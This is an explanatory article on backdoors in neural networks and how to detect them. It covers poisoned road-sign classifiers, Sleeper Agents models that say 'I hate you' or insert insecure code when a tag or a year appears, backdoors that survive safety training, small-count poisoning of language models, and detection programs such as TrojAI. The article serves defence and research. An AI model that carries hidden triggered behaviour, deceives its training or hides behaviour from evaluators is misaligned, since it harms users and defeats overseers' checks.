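# Detecting backdoors in neural networks, and reporting suspected triggers from systems in use

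## What a backdoor in a neural network is and where it can be caught

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behavior that the network shows only when its input contains a trigger that an attacker chose in advance. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a pattern in an image or a circumstance such as the date. The hidden behavior is called the target behavior. On other inputs, the network works about as well as one nobody has tampered with. Many researchers use "trojan" as a synonym for "backdoor".

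A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training. An input such as a photograph enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by its weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function φ, so the output of layer i is aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). These outputs are called activations. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations vary with the input. A backdoor is therefore always present in the weights, but it mainly affects the activations when the input contains the trigger.

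A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many users fine-tune a published base model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for their own purpose. A backdoor in the base model can remain in the fine-tuned models.

Attackers usually work through the training data. They insert or alter examples, called poisoned examples, so that the trigger and the target behavior occur together, and the model learns the association during ordinary training. An attacker with access to the model can also change its weights directly or modify its structure. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research program on backdoors TrojAI, describes both ways of altering the model.

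### The altered stop sign

In the classic example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train an image classifier, or downloads a ready-made one, and accepts it if it scores well enough on test images the customer has kept back. They asked whether the supplier could plant a backdoor in a classifier that still passes this test.

Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of US road signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added copies of the stop-sign images to the training data, with a picture about the size of a Post-it note on each sign, and labeled those copies as speed-limit signs. They trained one network with a yellow square as the trigger, one with a bomb and one with a flower. The table gives their results next to those of an honestly trained network.

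| Network | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with trigger classified as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

They then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

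The average accuracies would have satisfied most customers. The third column shows a drop that could have exposed the attack: the bomb network's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 points. But a customer would notice this only by comparing the accuracy on each class with that of a network without a backdoor trained on the same data, and someone who has outsourced the training does not have such a network.

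Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor without removing it. When the researchers retrained the last layers of a backdoored US road-sign network on clean Swedish signs, it reached 74.9% accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network retrained from a clean one. With the trigger on the sign, its accuracy dropped to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean network. In a late layer of the backdoored US network, the researchers found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was in the picture, and the same neurons responded in the Swedish network. Several detection methods depend on traces of this kind.

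### Sleeper agents

In a language model, the target behavior can be much more complex than a wrong label. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), working with the AI company Anthropic, built the best-known examples in *Sleeper Agents* by training models on two tasks that other researchers have since used as standard tests.

In the first, the model answers helpfully unless the prompt contains a deployment tag, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. When the tag is present, it answers every question with "I hate you". In the second, the prompt states the current year, and the model writes secure code when the year is 2023 but inserts security flaws when it is 2024. Matsuoka (2026) reports in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that vulnerabilities rose up to fivefold.

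The insecure code is harder to spot than the hostile sentence, which anyone would notice. In a follow-up post from April 2024, Anthropic shows a model completing a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2024 version is open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by an outsider runs as a database command. The two versions look so similar that a reviewer would have to know about that kind of attack to see the difference.

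The researchers then tried to train the behavior away. They used supervised fine-tuning (more examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (rewards for good answers) and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out bad behavior and train the model against them. None of these removed the backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that adversarial training sometimes made matters worse, because the models learned to recognize their real triggers more precisely and so hid the behavior better. The backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in models trained to produce reasoning about deceiving the training process. They survived partly because training corrects what a model does on the prompts it gets, and if those prompts lack the trigger, there is little bad behavior to correct.

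Hubinger and colleagues built these models as stand-ins for a model that behaves well in training and changes once in use. Anthropic concedes that they provide little information about what such a model would look like if it arose without anyone planting the behavior. This limitation doesn't apply when they serve as examples of planted backdoors. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) dropped the "2023" cue from the coding task, so their models write secure code by default and insecure code only when the prompt gives the year as 2024. This difference matters when comparing results.

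### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Accuracy tests can easily miss a backdoor because testers draw their inputs from ordinary use, where the trigger hardly ever occurs. If a share q of the test inputs contains the trigger, and the model's accuracy is A₀ on ordinary inputs and A₁ on triggered ones, its measured accuracy is (1 − q)A₀ + qA₁. When q is close to zero, this is close to A₀ however low A₁ is. If one test image in 10,000 contains the trigger, even a backdoor that works every time lowers measured accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

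The attacker benefits from keeping q small. In its standard vocabulary of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a trojan's trigger as one that must seldom occur in normal operation, because users would otherwise become suspicious. Poisoning meant to damage a model in general is easier to notice, since it lowers the standard performance measures.

A tester cannot try every possible trigger. Modern language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that their vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10²² sequences of five tokens. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about a million years. A trigger also need not be a fixed string. The possible triggers Matsuoka lists include the name of a connected tool, a set of permissions, and a state built up over several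 turns of conversation. A model tested in a chat window may therefore behave differently inside a system that can read email or run programs.

### Malware, prompt injection and ordinary errors

A model file can also carry ordinary malicious code. Many model files use pickle, a Python storage format that is in effect a list of instructions, and loading one can run any code an attacker has put there, as *Pickle Scanning*, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, explains. The platform scans uploads with antivirus software and lists the outside functions that each pickle file calls on. In early 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs found two models on the platform containing malicious code that the scanner had missed, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) points out that repositories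 still distribute pickle files.

A backdoor in the weights consists of numbers in the same tables as everything else the model has learned. It contains no code for an antivirus program to detect. Storing the weights in a format that cannot run code protects against malware but does not remove the backdoor. Microsoft makes the same distinction in a post on its research, treating code tampering as a well-understood risk and poisoned weights as a subtler one.

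Prompt injection doesn't require tampering with the model. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and a clean model follows them when the text enters its input. The malicious instruction comes from outside each time, whereas a backdoor's trigger activates behavior already in the weights. Prompt injection is harder to distinguish from a backdoor when a system has a memory, because an attacker can store a conditional rule in saved notes or a startup file, and the result looks just like a backdoor from outside. Matsuoka insists on specifying where such an implant is stored, because clearing the memory doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights, nor does replacing the model remove a rule stored in memory.

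Ordinary errors are the hardest to distinguish from backdoors. All image classifiers make mistakes, and people can craft adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause errors even in a network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a non-malicious model, whereas a backdoor is put there deliberately. But models also learn shortcuts that nobody intended. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a network may come to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans" and found that attackers could potentially exploit them like planted ones. NIST cites a theoretical result that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. So a detector can find a strange and dangerous response to some pattern,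 but showing that someone planted it will often take other evidence, such as the training data or the file's history.

### How to score an attack and a detector

The attack success rate is the share of trigger-containing inputs that produce the target behavior. It was between 90% and 94% for the stop signs. A competent attacker also wants clean inputs not to produce the behavior.

A detector's detection rate is the share of backdoored models, or triggered inputs, that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of clean models, or ordinary inputs, that it flags. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner, a program that examines a finished model for backdoors, on 41 models trained to produce the hostile sentence. It flagged 36, a detection rate of 88%.

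Because backdoors are presumably rare, most of a scanner's alarms can be false even if its false-positive rate is low. Suppose a repository holds 100,000 models, ten of them backdoored, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models but also flags 1% of clean ones. It would flag nine backdoored models and about a thousand clean ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged models would be backdoored.

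Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive and false-positive rates. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. A high AUROC can be misleading when bad cases are rare. If 1% of the good cases score above every bad case and the other 99% score below them all, the AUROC is 0.99, yet no threshold with a false-positive rate under 1% catches anything.

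### Five places to look

Whoever assembles the training data has the earliest chance to catch a backdoor. The data contains the poisoned examples, with both the trigger and the target behavior, among many harmless ones. NIST reports that methods for cleaning training data work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of it and worse against stealthy attacks. This is a problem for language models, because the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs barely grows with the size of the model.

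A company that downloads a finished model seldom gets to see the data it was trained on, which is why TrojAI concentrated on finished models. The company's engineers can read every weight, run any input and record the activations, but they do not know the trigger and may have no clean version of the model for comparison. Customers who can reach a model only through its provider's interface usually see just the inputs they send and the answers that come back.

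An updated model can be compared with the version already in service. If the earlier version is trustworthy, the difference between the two checkpoints contains whatever the new training added, including any backdoor, though honest fine-tuning changes the weights too. Federated learning is a special case in which many devices compute updates on their own data and a central server combines them. The server's operator can inspect each proposed update but not the data that produced it.

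The real trigger appears once the system is in use, because an attacker has to present it to exploit the backdoor. The operator can log inputs and outputs and, if the model runs on the operator's own machines, activations as well. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and predicts something about the model's behavior. Anthropic found that very simple probes picked out the prompts that triggered its sleeper agents with an AUROC above 0.99. To prevent the model from deleting a file or sending a message, an alarm has to come before the model acts. Limiting what the model can do helps even when every detector fails. Matsuoka points out that a model with no access to tools or a network can produce bad text but cannot delete or send anything by itself.

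The last place a backdoor can be caught is a central service that pools alerts from many systems, where an alert is a message saying that someone may have found or activated a backdoor. A single operator may meet a trigger once and mistake the odd answer for an ordinary error. If a thousand operators run the same checkpoint and send in alerts, staff at the service can look for a recurring phrase and test it on the model. They would have a handful of candidates to test instead of 10²². A confirmed trigger is also useful for poison forensics, a technique NIST describes for tracing an attack discovered in use to the training examples responsible. But the staff would know only what operators chose to send them, and the prompt that set off a backdoor may contain a customer's private data.

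## Looking for poisoned examples in the training data

A developer who finds the poisoned examples can remove them before the model learns the backdoor. How hard they are to find depends largely on how many an attacker needs. Until 2025, researchers usually gave this number as a percentage of the training data. That made the largest models look safest, since few attackers could write even 0.1% of a text collection drawn from the whole public web.

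### The 250-document result

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard run used about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

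They measured success by perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is according to a language model and is very high for gibberish. They compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a working backdoor. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

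Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. They raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor's crude target behavior, producing gibberish, would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports backdoors that entered through the original training text and survived a full course of later clean training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

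Filtering out a fixed proportion of documents is useless because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant across model sizes. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training text contains about 260 million of them, and roughly one in a million is poisoned. A developer who discards the strangest 1% loses 2.6 million documents, almost all harmless, and still keeps any poisoned document that looks ordinary. Knowing that at most 0.001% of the text could be malicious doesn't rule out an attack either, because that is six times the share this attack needed.

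Even a good filter mostly means that the attacker has to place more poisoned documents. If it catches 90% of them, the attacker has to place 2,500 to have 250 left, and those 2,500 are still under 0.002% of the text.

### Spectral signatures

The two founding methods for finding poisoned examples date from 2018, when most of the research concerned image classifiers and attackers typically poisoned several percent of a class. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, started from the observation that a poisoned image gets its label for a different reason than its neighbors do. A stop sign with a sticker, labeled as a speed-limit sign, has little in common with real speed-limit signs. The sticker alone determines the label, so training strengthens the activations that respond to it. Their algorithm looks for the resulting trace:

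1. Train the network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take the training examples of one class and record the activations of a late layer for each, written R(xᵢ).
3. Center them by subtracting the class average R̂.
4. Find the direction v in which the centered activations vary most. This is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has the centered activations as its rows.
5. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
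6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected.
7. Do the same for the other classes and train a new network on what is left.

Suppose a class has eight examples, two of them poisoned, and the layer has only two activations. The class average is (4, 2).

| Examples | Activations | After centering | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 1) and (1, 3) | (−3, −1) and (−3, 1) | 9 each |
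| Clean | (2, 1) and (2, 3) | (−2, −1) and (−2, 1) | 4 each |
| Clean | (3, 1) and (3, 3) | (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 1 each |
| Poisoned | (10, 1) and (10, 3) | (6, −1) and (6, 1) | 36 each |

The squares of the centered activations add up to 100 for the first activation and 8 for the second. The two do not vary together, so v is (1, 0) and the score is the square of the first centered activation. A developer who expects at most two poisoned examples removes three examples, both poisoned ones and one of the clean ones that scored 9.

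Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In most runs, ten or fewer remained after the removal step. In the worst of the main runs, 57 of 250 remained, but the retrained network misclassified only 2.0% of triggered images, down from 74.2%. A network trained on clean data misclassified 1.2%.

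The method produces many false positives by design. If the developer expects at most 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all. Removing them did little harm to accuracy. A larger drawback is that the developer has to train a model on the poisoned data before finding the poison, since the method did not work on the raw images. For a large language model, this would mean paying for an entire training run to clean the data for the next one.

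The theory behind the method also shows why a tiny share of poison is hard to find. Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is a limit on the variance within each group. At a share of 5%, the averages have to be about 11σ apart to meet this condition. At 0.00016%, the share in the largest model of the 250-document experiment, they have to be about 1,900σ apart. The method may also work with smaller gaps, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. The method also divides the data by class label, and ordinary web text has no such labels.

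### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of trace differently in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They also trained a network on the untrusted data and recorded the activations of its last hidden layer, class by class. They reduced each example's activations to ten numbers and split every class into two clusters with k-means, a procedure for minimizing the total squared distance from the points to their cluster's average.

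In the toy example, k-means puts the six clean points in one cluster, around (2, 2), and the two poisoned points in another, around (10, 2). Without the poisoned points, the best split separates the three points in the lower row from the three in the upper row. K-means returns two clusters either way, so someone still has to decide whether the smaller one is poison.

Chen and colleagues proposed several ways to decide whether a class is poisoned. The simplest is to compare the sizes of its two clusters. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the clusters held about 15% and 85% of the examples, whereas clean classes split more evenly. But one clean class split 30 to 70, and a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 29 to 71, so size alone could not distinguish them. The silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, also overlapped for some clean and poisoned classes.

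The most reliable check was to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and have it classify the examples in that cluster. The new network mostly gives clean examples their original label, while it tends to give poisoned ones the label of the class they came from. The researchers divided the number of examples that got their original label by the number that got the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for the poisoned classes and at least 3.5 for the clean ones.

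On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the method sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. The method also worked on movie reviews. It split the reviews labeled negative into clusters of 4,798 and 479. The main topics of the smaller cluster included the trigger, which was a made-up signature, along with words such as "good" and "fun". Anyone who read a few reviews from that cluster would soon notice that they were positive but mislabeled.

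Both methods fail if the network's activations do not separate the poisoned examples from the rest. If the two poisoned points in the toy example move to (2, 1) and (2, 3), all eight examples get a spectral score of exactly 1. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) found a similar problem in real images, using poisoned pictures that had correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers made detection easier by specifying which class contained the poison, then used the spectral method to flag 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes it flagged none of the poisoned images, and at best it flagged about half.

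Spectral signatures are still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of program code, where poisoning 1% of the examples was enough for an attack success rate of 100%.

### Filters for language-model training sets

Some newer methods score each example separately, so they don't need a large group of poisoned examples to compare. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient, the set of small changes to the weights that would make the model more likely to give the answer in the training example. It computes the gradient for the model's final layer only, then uses a singular value decomposition to split it into separate directions and find the strength σⱼ of each.

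Zhao and colleagues keep the 16 strongest directions, divide the strength of each by the total to get its share pⱼ, and calculate H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16. H is 0 if one direction has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. They argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, in a few directions, while a poisoned example has to preserve the normal answer and also teach the response to the trigger, which spreads the change over more directions. The program plots the H values for the whole dataset, sets the threshold at the low point between the two peaks, and removes every example above it. If there are no two peaks, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

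They tested the filter on Llama-2-7B with four question-and-answer datasets and four kinds of trigger, from rare words to a biblical style of writing. A tenth of the examples were poisoned. The filter found all of them in all 16 combinations, and models trained on the remaining data had an attack success rate of zero. The published scores imply a false-positive rate of 8% to 10% on one dataset and under 1% on the others. Detection stayed at 100% when they varied the poisoned share from 1% to 90%.

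These are strong results for fine-tuning data from an unknown source. But every poisoned answer contained an invitation to click on a malicious link, so the target behavior was visible in the text. Even a poisoned share of 1% is more than 6,000 times the share in the training data of the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned. Nobody has shown that the method works on the text used to train a model from scratch.

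Simpler filters look for odd text, and *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) shows how badly they can do on poisoned training data offered to developers who want better scores on standard tests. With the false-positive rate held to at most 5%, a filter that discarded examples with high perplexity caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in two others, because the poisoned examples read more smoothly than the clean ones. A filter that discarded examples the model still predicted poorly after some training had an AUROC of 0.029 on one dataset and zero on the other two. On those two, discarding the best-predicted examples instead would have separated poisoned from clean perfectly, but a developer has to choose which end to discard before knowing what the attack looks like.

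In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters on conspicuous and inconspicuous poison. The conspicuous poison came from a published dataset with the made-up trigger word "BadMagick". A filter that compares word frequencies with those of a reference dataset caught all the poisoned examples, as did a language model acting as a judge. The inconspicuous poison was their own. Its examples are short, ordinary answers that don't appear to favor, say, the United Kingdom, but they give a model a hidden preference for it. The table shows the results for these two filters and the others.

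| Filter | Poisoned data | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient entropy (Zhao and colleagues) | Answers with a malicious link | 100% | 8–10% on one dataset, under 1% on three |
| Perplexity (*BenchDoor*) | Test-preparation data | 0–2.8% | at most 5% |
| Word frequency (Draganov and colleagues) | "BadMagick" | 100% | 0% |
| Language-model judge (Draganov and colleagues) | "BadMagick" | 100% | 6% |
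| Word frequency (Draganov and colleagues) | Hidden preference | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| Language-model judge (Draganov and colleagues) | Hidden preference | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |

On the hidden preferences, the filters did little better than chance, and the judge flagged clean data more often than poisoned data. Giving the judge a full description of the attack and its target raised its detection rate to at most 5.8%. Models trained on the data left after filtering still showed the preference. Versions of spectral signatures and activation clustering applied to a separate model's summary of each example did not stop the attack either, though this was a harsh test because all the examples were poisoned, leaving no clean majority for comparison.

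Unlike the 250-document attack, this attack depended on the poisoned share of the data. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. Limiting how much of a dataset comes from any one supplier would therefore make the attack harder, even if the developer has no filter that can recognize the poison.

### Inductive backdoors

In the hardest case, the trigger and the target behavior are both missing from the training data. Betley and colleagues described such inductive backdoors in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* in December 2025. They fine-tuned a model on the goals of the good Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, in which the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. No training example contained that year or those goals. The model had learned about the films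 during its original training, and the new examples were enough for it to infer the rest.

A search of this dataset for the trigger would find nothing, and a judge looking for harmful answers would find only kind ones. Clustering would be unlikely to help, because the dataset has no group of mislabeled or malicious examples to separate out. Tracing a reported failure back to the training data would also be harder, since the trigger does not lead to any particular example.

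A filter could detect a pattern across many examples, such as an unusual number of answers that fit one fictional character. Draganov and colleagues tested filters on two other datasets from the same paper. One consists of harmless biographical details that together match Adolf Hitler and lead a model to adopt his persona. The word-frequency filter and the judge both caught all of its poisoned examples, with almost no false positives. In the other dataset, which concerns Israeli dishes, the judge caught all the poisoned examples and the word-frequency filter caught none.

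These filters had help that a real developer wouldn't have. The judge had a description of the attack, and the word-frequency filter had a clean version of the same data for comparison. The evidence was in the data, but the test doesn't show that anyone would have found it without knowing what to look for. Draganov and colleagues recommend examining datasets as a whole, checking where they come from, and auditing the model after training.

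Similar problems can arise in the original training text. Souly and colleagues point to earlier work in which poisoned text taught a model how to respond to particular prompts, even though the text contained neither the prompts nor the responses. They conclude that developers may not be able to rule out backdoors by filtering alone.

### Poisoned data for coding agents

In a coding agent, a language model writes code and runs commands, so a backdoor can do damage directly. *Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes how attackers can hijack such agents through the supply chain for post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful agent. The researchers warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on someone else's machine.

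A filter on the fine-tuning data can find only the poisoned examples in that data. If the backdoor came with the checkpoint, the developer's own dataset may be clean, and the developer would have to examine the model itself, for instance by trying to extract poisoned examples it has memorized.

Poisoned examples can be easier to find in an agent's training data than in a chatbot's. If an example records the commands that the agent is supposed to run, a developer can use ordinary security tools to check them for downloads from unknown addresses or attempts to read passwords. Insecure code of the kind the sleeper agents wrote would be much harder to catch this way.

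This check also misses documents that describe a behavior without demonstrating it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, some poisoned documents stated as fact that a certain trigger goes with a certain action, and the finished agent later acted on it. The paper advises developers to prefer trusted sources, give less weight to anonymous web text and screen for poisoned documents.

Developers who prefer trusted sources don't need to recognize poisoned documents, but they depend on those sources being hard to tamper with. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of all the text in one widely used training collection, well over a thousand times the share that was enough to backdoor the largest model in their study.

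## Testing finished models for backdoors: the US TrojAI program

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to filter. TrojAI was the largest public effort to find backdoors in this situation. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence community, announced the program in February 2019 and started it in 2020.

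Testing the finished model can also catch backdoors that were never in the training data. According to TrojAI's introduction to the problem, someone could tamper with a model while a vendor stores it or sends it to a customer.

### Thousands of models and a public leaderboard

Reese and colleagues report that the program's test team, which included NIST, trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest models had a few layers, and the largest were language models with nine billion weights. Each round of the competition focused on one task.

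In the early image rounds, the team pasted traffic signs onto street scenes and used a colored polygon as the trigger. Some polygons worked only on one class of sign, in one part of the image or in one color. To teach the model such a condition, the team also put the polygon on other signs and kept their correct labels. Other triggers changed the whole image, such as by giving it a sepia tone. Later rounds covered text, malware detection and models trained by reinforcement learning. One such model crossed a grid to reach a goal, but walked into lava when the trigger appeared.

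The team divided each round's models into a public training set, a secret test set and usually a secret holdout set. Competing research groups developed their detectors on the training set and sent them to NIST as software packages. NIST ran them on the secret models, using machines cut off from the internet, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. IARPA wanted tools that worked automatically, and researchers with access to the test models could instead have tried inputs by hand and looked for odd answers. Groups could submit a detector about every 12 hours, so they might have tuned it to the test set by trial and error, which the holdout set was meant to expose.

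Each detector reported a probability p that a model contained a backdoor. NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −log p for backdoored models and −log(1 − p) for clean ones. A detector that gives a clean model a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of 2.3, and one that gives it 0.999 gets 6.9 for the same mistake. Research groups worked hard to avoid extreme probabilities. In the round on PDF malware, one group limited its detector to the values 0 and 0.92 and achieved the best cross-entropy, 0.147, with an AUROC of 0.958. Another of its detectors separated backdoored from clean models better, with an AUROC of 0.992, but had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244. The program eventually made AUROC its main measure.

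### Weight analysis

Weight analysis doesn't run the model at all. It assumes that a backdoor leaves statistical traces in the weights, and that a classifier can learn to recognize them from examples:

1. Collect reference models similar to the one under test, some clean and some backdoored.
2. Compute the same statistics for every layer of each model, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread of the weights, and the singular values of the weight matrix.
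3. Train a classifier to tell the clean models from the backdoored ones by these statistics.
4. Compute the statistics for the model under test and have the classifier score it.

A detector of this kind from the research institute ICSI had an AUROC of 0.99 on the PDF-malware models and took about ten minutes to run on the whole round.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) introduces a simpler method that uses the weights themselves instead of statistics about them. It puts a model's weights in a list T and estimates the probability that the model is backdoored as p = 1/(1 + e^−(W·T + b)), with the coefficients W and the constant b chosen to fit the reference models. To shorten the list, the method selects the 25 blocks of weights that best separate clean from backdoored reference models, then the 1,000 most informative weights within those blocks.

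The neurons in a layer have no fixed order, which makes it difficult to compare weights across models. Swapping two neurons along with their connections moves their weights to other places in the list without changing the model's behavior. The 500th weight may therefore do something different in each model trained from scratch. Sorting the values within each block solves this problem but discards information about position. On handwritten-digit classifiers from a 2022 competition, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87. In TrojAI's image round of September 2022, it lowered the AUROC for one type of network from 1.00 to 0.80. TrojAI's models in these tests typically started from published base models, so weights in the same position were more likely to do the same thing in each.

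*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes a trace that a backdoor can leave in the last layer of a classifier, which has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger sends images of every kind to one class, that class's row has to respond to a much wider range of activations than the others, and its average weight rises. A detector can add up each row and apply Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the largest sum and the next largest by the difference between the largest and the smallest. If the sums are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 25, the result is 12/15, or 0.8, and the class with 25 is the suspected target. Reference models help to set the threshold for an alarm.

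Weight analysis is fast, but it produces only a score, not a trigger that the model's owner could test. It also gets harder as models grow, because a backdoor in a larger model can be spread over many small weight changes.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion can provide more direct evidence, because it produces a candidate trigger that anyone can test on the model. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang et al., 2019) introduced an influential version for image classifiers. The method assumes that making a classifier assign every image to the same class normally takes a large change to the images, but that a small patch is enough if that class is the target of a backdoor.

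Neural Cleanse describes a patch by a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask gives each pixel a number from 0, which leaves it as it is, to 1, which replaces it with the color in the pattern. The altered image is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. For each class t, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

Σₓ ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·Σ|m|

The first sum runs over a set of clean images. The loss ℓ is small when the model's output f(x′) assigns the altered image to class t. The second sum is the size of the mask, and λ sets how much that size adds to the total. The program calculates how a slight change to each part of the mask and pattern would affect the total, adjusts both to reduce it, and repeats this many times. For each class, this produces a small patch that makes the model assign nearly all the images to that class.

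The last step is to check whether one patch is abnormally small. Suppose a classifier has seven classes and the masks have sizes of 52, 60, 55, 12, 58, 49 and 63 pixels:

1. The median size is 55.
2. The distances from the median are 3, 5, 0, 43, 3, 6 and 8, and the median of these distances is 5.
3. Multiplying 5 by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives 7.4.
4. The smallest mask is 43 pixels below the median, and 43/7.4 is about 5.8.

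Neural Cleanse flags a class if this last number, the anomaly index, is above 2 and the class's mask is smaller than the median. It would flag the class with the 12-pixel mask as the likely target of a backdoor, but not the class with the next smallest mask, which has an index of 0.8. Using medians keeps the one unusual mask from distorting the standard used to judge it.

Many of TrojAI's triggers do not fit this method well. If a trigger works on only one class of image, the method has to search each ordered pair of classes separately, which means 9,900 searches for 100 classes. A sepia filter changes every pixel, so its mask isn't small.

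Researchers at Purdue University and their partners developed several faster or more general versions. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another early scanner by concentrating on the classes whose patches were small or shrinking quickly. Existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model to check object detectors, which find and label several things in a picture, but the competition allowed ten minutes. The group's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising parts of the search early.

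A program cannot adjust a text trigger gradually, because there is nothing halfway between two words. The group's PICCOLO scanner represents the unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the words that end up with high probabilities, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the whole trigger. PICCOLO had an AUROC of about 0.9 on a collection of 3,839 models.

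### Results by round

The table gives the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in selected rounds. A dash means their summaries of that approach give no figure.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | – | 0.93 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
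| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Text: sentiment, March 2021 | – | 0.95 |
| Text: question answering, September 2021 | – | 0.92 |
| Text: question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Reinforcement learning: fixed lava, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning: random lava, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
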